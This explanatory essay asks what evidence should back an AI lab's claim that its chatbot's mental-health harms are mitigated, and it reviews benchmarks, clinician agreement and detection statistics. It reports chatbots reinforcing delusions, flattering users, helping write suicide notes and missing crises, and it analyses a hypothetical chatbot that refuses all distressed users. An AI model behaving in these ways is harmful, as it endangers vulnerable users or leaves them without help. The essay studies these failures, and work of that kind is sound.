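# What evidence should back a lab's claim that a chatbot's psychological harms are mitigated

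## The claim, the harms and what "mitigated" can mean

About 900 million people a week use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Many people turn to chatbots with loneliness, anxiety or more serious problems, and in surveys, between 24% and 49% of users report using them for mental health. Psychiatrists, journalists and bereaved families have linked some of these conversations to suicides, delusions and unhealthy attachment. Developers have responded by changing their products and announcing that the changes worked. A *mitigation claim* is a developer's public statement that it has reduced a psychological harm of its chatbot or brought that harm under control. Medicine, drug regulation and consumer law have already faced the question of what evidence would justify similar claims about other products.

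Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made such a claim on 14 October 2025. He wrote on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*. OpenAI had earlier made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it worse for users who had no such problems. Now it would give the chatbot more personality and, from December, allow erotica for verified adults. A day later Altman added that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very different from users who are not". The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* noted that he had not explained how the company would identify them.

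Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and has since left the company, replied in the New York Times two weeks later. He wrote that if OpenAI had strong reason to believe it was ready, "it should show its work", and added, "Prove it." Tangermann quotes both lines in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI had published some numbers in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), including an estimate that its updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Adler called the release a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI gave the share of users showing signs of crisis without the same figure for earlier months. In the essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he asks for regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, like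 those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters. An earlier post by Adler, quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, gives a reason not to let AI companies choose the figures themselves, which is that they are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

Altman's sentence makes two claims, that OpenAI had reduced the harm and that it could therefore safely loosen the product. Evidence for the first doesn't automatically support the second, because a chatbot with more personality and fewer restrictions is a different product from the one OpenAI had measured. OpenAI dropped the erotica plan in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), investors and staff had safety concerns, and the system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. On 14 October 2026, a year to the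 day after Altman's post, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety.

### The harms

Altman did not say which "serious mental health issues" the post referred to. OpenAI's account names three areas: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These are also the three that come up most in clinical and press reports.

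A chatbot could make an existing suicidal crisis worse by supplying information about methods, agreeing that things are hopeless, or keeping a person talking who ought to be talking to someone else. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, they also alleged in an amended complaint that OpenAI had instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users brought up self-harm. Even if all these allegations are true, they concern one death and don't show how many people in a similar state chatbots have harmed or helped.

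Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (fixed beliefs that survive contrary evidence) or hallucinations. Mania is a state of abnormally raised energy and mood, sometimes with grandiose delusions. "AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, went through the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept the patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read the files of the 73 who remained. According to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers judged that chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 patients,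 or 0.013%. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already held. In only 3, it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone who had none. About 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with about 18% of 17 patients who used chatbots in an everyday way. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes first-episode patients as possibly the most vulnerable group.

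The 0.013% figure does not measure the risk of using a chatbot. The denominator is patients of one hospital system, including an unknown number who never used a chatbot, and a case was counted only if someone had mentioned the chatbot in the notes. Clinicians who don't ask about chatbot use will usually not find out about it. Both problems lower the figure. It could also be too high, because "judged to have made symptoms worse" is an opinion based on a patient's file, which can't show how the same patient would have done without the chatbot.

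Emotional dependence is the hardest of the three to define. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the research on compulsive use without proposing it as an established diagnosis. Attachment alone can't count as harm, because many people describe their bond with a chatbot as good for them.

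For a wider list there is a review in *npj Digital Medicine* from August 2026. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. (A scoping review maps what research exists; it doesn't pool results into an estimate.) From the conceptual papers among them the reviewers drew 22 types of risk and harm and sorted these into five groups:

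- direct psychiatric and psychological harm, such as worsened suicidality or psychosis, manipulation, and damage to a patient's relationship with a human therapist;
- relational and behavioural harm, such as dependence, or mistaking the chatbot for a source of real therapy;
- cognitive and educational harm, chiefly from handing one's thinking over to the chatbot;
- safety failures in the chatbot's output, among them false information, bias and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right;
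- governance, privacy and structural risks, from leaks of sensitive data to the sudden shutdown of a service that people lean on.

Diel and colleagues note that the first three groups are harms to people, whereas the last two are things that may lead to harm. This distinction matters for mitigation claims because a developer can directly fix a safety failure in the output, but can only hope that fewer people are harmed as a result.

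The evidence under these headings is thin. Of 29 studies on chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to researcher-written scenarios. Of 7 papers on AI psychosis, 6 were conceptual and the seventh also tested replies. There were 36 papers on dependence, but 19 were correlational surveys taken at a single point in time. Diel and colleagues concluded that it remains unclear how often the direct psychiatric harms occur and how they affect users, and they found no research on whether bad replies worsen mental health. Their search ended in November 2025, so it missed the Vanderbilt count. They also excluded papers mainly about benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

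No reporting system fills the gap either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 accounts from people who came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed someone. The researchers used these accounts because no surveillance data existed, and they explicitly declined to infer from them how common the harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

### From a reply to a clinical event

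A chatbot's replies can lead to psychological harm in four steps, and a developer can intervene or measure at any of them. The first is model behaviour, or how the chatbot tends to reply in a given situation, for instance by endorsing a grandiose idea. The second is exposure, when a real person receives such replies, whether once or for hours every night. The third is a change in that person's mental state, which exposure may cause and which can affect beliefs, mood, sleep and contact with other people. The fourth is a clinical event that may follow and that a doctor or registry could record, such as a suicide attempt, an emergency admission or a relapse.

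*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case from London that has all four steps. A 13-year-old girl exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over about three months. It gave her false information about another young person's feelings for her, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents brought her to an emergency department, she had not slept for a week, had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. She also had a fever, a fast heartbeat and a week of cold symptoms, and the doctors ordered extensive physical investigations. A chat log can establish what the chatbot wrote and when, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of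 several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

The steps also interact. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to produce delusional thinking, so the same reply can harm one person and not another. Tests with simulated users (language models playing people with particular psychiatric problems) are consistent with this. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), risk was highest where otherwise supportive behaviour reinforced the mechanism behind the simulated user's problem, and it built up over the conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a similar build-up in real users over days or weeks, with compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal from other people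 sometimes coming before any obvious crisis. In such cases, a reviewer may find no single reply to mark as unsafe.

Causation can also run the other way, because people who are already unwell may seek out the chatbot. One study in the Diel review followed 3,843 adolescents at two points and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

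Some invented numbers show why an improvement at the start of the chain may not reach the end. Suppose a million distressed people talk to a chatbot in a year and 100,000 of them receive a harmful reply. Suppose 1% of those get seriously worse as a result, and 5% of those who get worse have a clinical event. That makes

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 50 events.

Now the developer cuts the number of people who receive harmful replies by 80%, to 20,000. If the other two rates hold, events fall from 50 to 10. But those rates are averages. If all 50 events came from a few thousand people in very long conversations, and the fix works only in short ones, there will still be 50 events. Treating the 80% as a measure of harm prevented makes it a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters on the assumption that it predicts that outcome.

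### Five readings of "mitigated"

"We have mitigated the harm" can mean at least five things, depending on which step the speaker has in mind and what they compare the new chatbot with.

- *The test reading.* On the same set of test prompts, marked by the same criteria, the new model gives a smaller share of bad replies than the old one.
- *The exposure reading.* In production traffic, which is to say real conversations between the public and the deployed chatbot, fewer people receive bad replies over a given period than before the change.
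- *The version reading.* Over a stated period, people who use the new version suffer less of the harm than the same people would have suffered with the previous version.
- *The no-chatbot reading.* Over a stated period, people who use the chatbot suffer no more of the harm than the same people would have suffered without it, doing whatever they would have done instead.
- *The acceptable-risk reading.* The harm that remains is below a limit that someone has set and can defend.

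Meeting one of these readings doesn't guarantee meeting the next. The test and exposure readings can lead to different conclusions because test prompts may not resemble what people type, and because the rate of bad replies can fall while the total rises. If bad replies drop from 10 to 5 per thousand conversations while the number of conversations triples, the total rises by 50%. A new version can meet the version reading just by improving on a bad predecessor, and it can meet the no-chatbot reading despite being worse than a good one. The acceptable-risk reading requires value judgments as well as data, including who gets to decide what is acceptable and whether benefits to some users may offset harm to others.

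Altman's promise to "safely relax" restrictions only makes sense on something like the acceptable-risk reading of "mitigated". OpenAI's own technical use of the word is much weaker. In the five-step process it published two weeks later, "Mitigate the risks" is the fourth step and consists of further training and product changes intended to reduce unsafe outcomes. The fifth step is checking that these changes improved safety, so a developer can have mitigated a harm in this sense before knowing whether anything got better. The reductions OpenAI reported bear on the test and exposure readings, because they measure the chatbot's replies and not what happened to the people who read them.

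### A chatbot that refuses every distressed user

Imagine a developer releases a version of its chatbot that detects distress without error. At the first sign of distress, the chatbot sends one fixed message with a crisis line number and closes the conversation. Nothing else about the product changes.

If "mitigated" means doing well on a test, this chatbot may well get a perfect score. It never endorses a delusion or describes a method of suicide, so it will pass any marking scheme that only lists forbidden content, but it will fail one that also requires warmth or some attempt to find out how much danger the person is in. OpenAI's guidelines call for empathy, but the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. Platformer notes that there is little agreement on what a chatbot should do when someone expresses thoughts of self-harm. Messages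 pointing to a hotline are probably better than nothing, but they "can easily be ignored".

The exposure reading leads to the same conclusion for the same reason. Some users who have been turned away will leave, and others will come back having learned to hide how they feel. A perfect detector would still catch those who hide their distress, but any real one would miss some. The developer's count of distressed users would therefore fall both because some had left and because others went undetected.

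We don't know whether users fare better than with the previous version, and we can't find out by reading the replies. Suppose that among 1,000 distressed users, the old chatbot caused 20 to deteriorate seriously and prevented 50 others from doing so. Refusal would avoid the 20 cases but no longer prevent the 50, so 30 more people would deteriorate than before. If the old chatbot had instead harmed 50 and protected 20, refusal would mean 30 fewer people deteriorated. The Diel review doesn't help decide which case is closer to the truth.

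The no-chatbot reading is the one that refusal nearly satisfies by design, since a chatbot that turns away a person in distress is, for that person, nearly the same as no chatbot. Being turned away might itself hurt, though. The Diel review includes interviews with 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate after its shutdown, many of whom grieved as if someone had died. A refusal is a smaller loss than that, but it comes at a worse moment. Refusal also does little to prevent emotional dependence, which can grow through months of cheerful conversation in which the user never shows distress and so never triggers a refusal.

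With the first set of invented numbers, the refusing chatbot roughly satisfies the no-chatbot reading for people in distress but fails the version reading. A chatbot that helped nobody and used to cause 20 people to deteriorate, but now causes only 10 to, satisfies the version reading and fails the no-chatbot one.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what the limit counts. The refusing chatbot would meet any limit on harmful replies to distressed users, because it produces none. But if the limit is on how many people deteriorate, the developer has to check how people are actually doing.

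### The vocabulary of trials

The version and no-chatbot readings both refer to what would have happened to the same people under a different condition, which no one can observe. Researchers usually get round this with a *randomised trial*, in which they assign participants to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. The *control group* does not get the thing being tested. It may get the previous version, some other app or nothing, and this choice determines which reading the trial can test.

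Random assignment can establish the effects only of what is assigned, as a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The researchers tested whether its humanlike voice mode affected well-being and found that it made no difference. The people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes, but participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more, and random assignment to the voice mode can't determine which.

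Researchers often report the difference between two groups as an *effect size in standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one group's average ends up 1 point better than the other's, the effect size is 1/5, or 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group is doing better than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This measure suits outcomes on which everyone has a score, such as loneliness or low mood, but an average can improve while a few people get much worse. For suicide attempts or admissions, researchers compare the number of events in each group.

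A *confidence interval* expresses how much an estimate might be off because of chance in who took part and who landed in which group. Researchers construct a 95% interval by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a small effect measured in standard deviations, with *n* people in each of two groups, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/*n*) either side of the estimate. If the estimated improvement is 0.2, the interval with 100 people per group goes from −0.08 to 0.48, which is compatible with anything from slight harm to a sizeable benefit. With 1,600 per group it goes from 0.13 to 0.27. To show that users are no worse off, the interval has to exclude every worsening large enough to matter, and someone has to decide how large that is before seeing the results. An interval that includes zero, often reported as "no significant difference", doesn't necessarily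 meet that standard.

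## Tests that score what the chatbot says

Most published evidence for mitigation claims comes from *response tests*, which score what a chatbot says, not what happens to the person using it. Examples include the before-and-after scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and Common Sense Media's (2025) finding that chatbots missed clear signs of crisis in its test of mental health support for teenagers. Response tests are useful because they are fast, they don't expose anyone in crisis to an untried model, and the same simulated user can talk to both the old and new versions.

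### How a response test is built

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The mental health company Spring Health developed it, and the company's staff compared the test's results with clinicians' judgments (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*).

Clinicians first wrote ten profiles of imaginary users. Each profile specifies the person's age, gender, ethnicity and symptoms, one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts. Profiles with no risk are useful because, without them, a chatbot that answers every sad remark with a hotline number would look very safe.

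A language model then plays each profile and talks to the chatbot for up to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Bentley and colleagues used three models to play the users and tested three chatbots, so their ten profiles produced 90 conversations. Some other tests send a single prompt and score a single reply. These need less computation, but they can't detect a chatbot that starts well and gets worse as the conversation goes on. In the 810 simulated conversations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, risk built up most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis.

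The next step is to mark the conversation against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. The VERA-MH rubric covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human help, keeps the conversation supportive and respects its limits as an AI. Under each heading, the chatbot's behaviour counts as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. The worst behaviour under a heading determines the rating, so nine kind replies can't make up for one that describes a suicide method.

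Finally, clinicians grade the conversations, and so does an *automated judge*, a language model given the same rubric. If the judge's ratings match the clinicians' closely enough, evaluators can use it to grade thousands of conversations that no clinician reads.

Choices at each stage affect the score. In *A clinically validated framework*, the model playing the user was instructed to provoke a failure, and the conversation ended when that model marked the attempt a success, or after ten turns. The scores describe how a chatbot performs under pressure and don't estimate what ordinary users encounter. Scores also depend on which models play the user and do the grading. With Anthropic models in both roles, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). With OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, it scored 1.9. That was still better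 than the runner-up's 3.02 in the original test, so Claude kept first place. An absolute score therefore means little unless the developer discloses which models filled each role. Comparing two versions under identical conditions is more reliable.

The wording of simulated users' messages can also make a test easy or hard. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models tested generally handled explicit statements of risk better than ambiguous ones. A developer could therefore get a good score by testing only with simulated users who say plainly what is wrong.

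### Transluce's evaluation

On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published what it describes as the most expansive independent evaluation of this kind. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This produced over 50,000 conversations, about 650 per variant, with more than a million messages in total.

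Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are less clear-cut, such as helping with creative writing about suicide when details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. The evaluators checked the simulated users and the judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about production traffic.

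The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide, and recent models helped users connect with other people much more often than older ones did. Because the same simulated users talked to old and new models, this is good evidence that the harms are mitigated in the sense that newer models behave better on the test.

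The improvements range from a fall from 69% to 36%, which removes about half of the bad conversations, to a fall from 82% to 2%, which removes nearly all of them. A developer whose model scores near 36% can't rely on the general finding that newer models do better. These percentages also don't estimate how often chatbots reinforce real users' delusions, because many of the 157 simulated users were designed to be difficult cases.

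Many of the remaining failures arise when the model treats the user's situation as a practical task and, for example, helps write a farewell note. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then supply the text they wanted anyway. If a test adds points for the support and subtracts points for the text, the reply gets a mediocre score, and readers can't tell from it that the model did something dangerous. Transluce avoids this by reporting a separate rate for each behaviour.

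A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research from October 2026 in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. This is consistent with the improvement Transluce found, since models can make referrals much more often than before and still omit many.

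#### Consumer apps and developer interfaces

Most evaluators test a model through its *API*, the interface software developers use to send it text and get a reply. The public uses an app instead, where the company can add hidden instructions, filters and banners with crisis numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to check whether this difference makes products look more dangerous in API tests than they are. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the app.

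For recent models, API results seem to be a reasonable guide to the replies people get. Transluce could test the older models only through the API because their developers had already withdrawn them from the apps, and it cautions that these models may have behaved differently with the safeguards consumers had at the time. The 69 to 82% figure is a fair baseline for comparing models, but it does not measure what ChatGPT users received in 2024 or 2025.

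#### Terms of access

OpenAI and Anthropic also helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios, the two companies scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. This protects users' privacy but leaves the evaluator dependent on the companies' scanning. If a company's software doesn't detect a certain kind of distress, the simulated users won't learn to express it from those data.

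Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also disclosed conditions that might affect its independence, access and transparency, following AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The transcripts, user profiles, rubrics and judges' results are public too, so someone who doubts a score can read and regrade the conversations behind it. This is impossible when a developer publishes only a percentage.

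### Open and protected tests

OpenAI released its own test, MentalHealthBench, three weeks later. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as an open benchmark for realistic conversations about mental health, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left a gap in testing everyday matters such as a difficult relationship, ordinary stress or how to support a friend. In these conversations, a chatbot needs accuracy, practical judgment and respect for people's freedom to decide for themselves. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, which would be about four per conversation.

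A test of everyday conversations should give a low score to a chatbot that refuses every distressed user, because refusing isn't helpful. It should also more closely resemble the conversations in which emotional dependence develops. But no test that scores conversations one at a time can detect the dependence itself.

A company that writes its own benchmark decides what counts as a good reply. Publishing the benchmark lets others examine that decision, but it also lets any developer train a model on the test conversations or close imitations of them. The score can then rise without the model getting better at conversations outside the test.

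Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) publish the methods and a league table for *K-Bench*, but keep the test prompts, the schedules for what each simulated patient reveals and the scoring examples private so that the test is harder to game. Outsiders can't inspect this material, so they have to trust the people running the test.

K-Bench tests 125 configurations, each a model with a particular set of instructions and reasoning setting, on the same 200 simulated cases. The cases involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk at all. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, with only 0.01 points between the leaders. Scores for handling risk varied more, from 52 to 96. Nearly every configuration did well on clinical judgment, where the average was 99.8, but the average for exploring risk (finding out more about the danger the person is in) was 79.9. A developer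 who quoted only the overall score would omit the part on which models differ most.

When leading models all score near the maximum, a test is *saturated* and can no longer show which is safer. HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use in their model reports, may have a similar problem. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used three automated judges to compare 20 models on the benchmark's 610 mental health conversations and found that the top models were statistically tied.

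### How far clinicians agree

All these tests assume that experts can recognise a good reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* by asking three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Each psychiatrist rated every reply on eight aspects of safety and quality, with the same instructions and a calibrated rubric.

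The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance from raters and error)

An ICC of 1 means the raters always agree, and one near 0 means the rating depends almost entirely on who gave it. The eight aspects had ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum, so 70 to 91% of the variation had nothing to do with which reply the psychiatrists were reading. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

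Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so random carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. Interviews showed that the raters had different clinical philosophies. Some put safety first, some gave priority to keeping the person engaged, and others stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces an arithmetic compromise and discards the reasoning behind them.

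The VERA-MH study came out very differently. Six clinicians took part, three of whom rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77. Bentley and colleagues used *Krippendorff's alpha*, defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

At 0.77, the clinicians disagreed 23% as often as they would have by chance. The automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

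Part of the gap comes from using different statistics. The ICC falls when the replies are similar in quality, even if raters differ only slightly, so the two numbers are not on the same scale. But I don't expect the choice of statistic to explain most of the gap, and the tasks were also quite different.

Jafari and colleagues asked raters to grade how good or safe a reply was. The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear question about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians with opposing philosophies can easily agree on whether it had. All six VERA-MH clinicians also worked for Spring Health, trained together on the rubric and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations.

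Two other studies support this explanation. In *A clinically validated framework*, 27 clinicians answered the broad question of how concerning a chatbot's replies were, and they agreed little (ICC 0.31). In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave identical answers on 98.2% of the items about clinical judgment but on only 65.7% of their ratings of suicide risk severity.

Agreement percentages like these need care because they don't account for chance. If chatbots pass an item 95% of the time, two raters who tick "pass" at random at that rate, without reading anything, will still agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. The same caution applies to the K-Bench judge, which matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while individual clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks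 and so is easier to match than another individual.

The VERA-MH result shows that trained colleagues can apply one rubric consistently and that a language model can imitate them. It doesn't show that clinicians elsewhere would have chosen the same rubric, and the disagreement among the three psychiatrists suggests that many wouldn't. The result also comes from an early version of the test. Spring Health (2026) has since asked for public comment on an extension that covers harm from other people, and Bentley and colleagues call for outside validation of updated versions.

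### What real conversations contain

A test score applies to production traffic only if the simulated users resemble real ones, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The 27 clinicians in *A clinically validated framework* rated the simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. The VERA-MH clinicians were less convinced that the simulated users were realistic and that the conversations reflected the intended level of risk.

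Vowels and colleagues compared the language of their simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison doesn't test whether the simulated suicidal patients sound like real ones.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looked at 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the study is largely a developer's audit of its own product.

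The researchers first ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published tests. Two of the tests were saturated, with every model scoring close to 100%. They then sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An automated judge flagged 800 of these for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier, a program that watches for such content, had already caught 456 of the 800. Clinicians read the rest and found 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those cases but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

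Some real users expressed risk in ways that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how urgent they were. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages. Another case depended on the meaning of "SH", an abbreviation that was ambiguous in context.

In one of the three failures, the chatbot calmed the user down without giving a hotline number, and the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone. The study's criteria still count this as a failure. That may be right, since a passing urge can return, but a test that scores only the chatbot's responses can't show whether it did.

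In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. When a study finds no failures in *n* conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so Stamatis and colleagues give an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5% of conversations. However, only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk. For people at risk, the relevant result is six successes out of six, which has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% and so doesn't rule out a failure rate of almost half.

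### Counting rare conversations

General-purpose chatbots have an even harder problem because crises make up a smaller share of their traffic. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of a million conversations show signs of psychosis or mania, and the true share (the *prevalence*) is 0.07%. Its detector flags 90% of the real cases (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 99.9% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

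| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged conversations, or about 39%, are real. The detector makes a mistake on just one in a thousand harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that the mistakes outnumber the real cases it finds. In general,

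share of flags that are real = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)).

A specificity of 99.9% is also optimistic. In the Ash sample, where prevalence was 1%, the judge's specificity was 99.2% and 6 of its 11 flags were correct. At a prevalence of 0.07%, only 8% of the same judge's flags would be correct, even if it never missed a real case.

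This makes trends in the number of flags poor evidence of mitigation. If the real cases in the example fall by half, from 700 to 350, flags fall from 1,629 to about 1,315, a drop of only 19%. If instead nothing changes for users but a detector update raises specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%, flags fall to about 1,130, a larger drop of 31%.

A developer can correct for false alarms if it knows the detector's error rates:

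estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the figures above, this gives back 0.07%. But if the specificity is really 99.85% rather than 99.9%, the same 1,629 flags imply a prevalence of about 0.014%, a fifth as high. To trust the estimate, the developer has to know the specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the 600 conversations in the Ash sample could only narrow it to between 98.1% and 99.7%.

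Clinicians can remove many of the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, at least when they agree on what the conversations show. The missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, 70 of them are among the 998,371 conversations that the detector did not flag, so a clinician would have to read about 14,000 of those to expect to find one.

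## Whether better answers show that people are harmed less

Suppose a developer has run a careful test, corrected for its detector's errors, and found that its new model gives far fewer bad replies than the old one. To conclude that the new model harms fewer people, it needs four premises:

1. Certain replies cause harm.
2. The test identifies those replies.
3. The new model gives fewer of them to real users.
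4. Nothing else gets worse by enough to cancel the gain.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. A response test alone shows only that the new model gives fewer replies that the test counts as bad, in the conversations the test contains.

### The case for relying on tests

Response tests are fast and don't expose anyone in crisis to the model being tested. They also allow a controlled comparison, which Transluce points out real traffic can't provide because no two people have the same conversation. Speed also matters for safety because a study of users takes weeks or months, during which people would keep talking to the worse model.

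It takes little argument to show that the worst replies cause harm. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that explains suicide methods, and no developer should wait for such a trial before removing the behaviour. This is a very good reason to make the change, but a weaker reason to announce that it has reduced harm, because the announcement can wait for data on users.

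A clean test result can also be strong evidence about a model's replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds that the model's rate of harmful replies is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Both figures assume that the test prompts resemble what users type. For conclusions about harm to people, Kaur adds a condition from medicine: a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

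### What validates a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers distinguish a surrogate endpoint from a *clinical endpoint*, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, define as a characteristic that reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. A chatbot's test score is not a clinical endpoint. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, likewise notes that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve actual harm.

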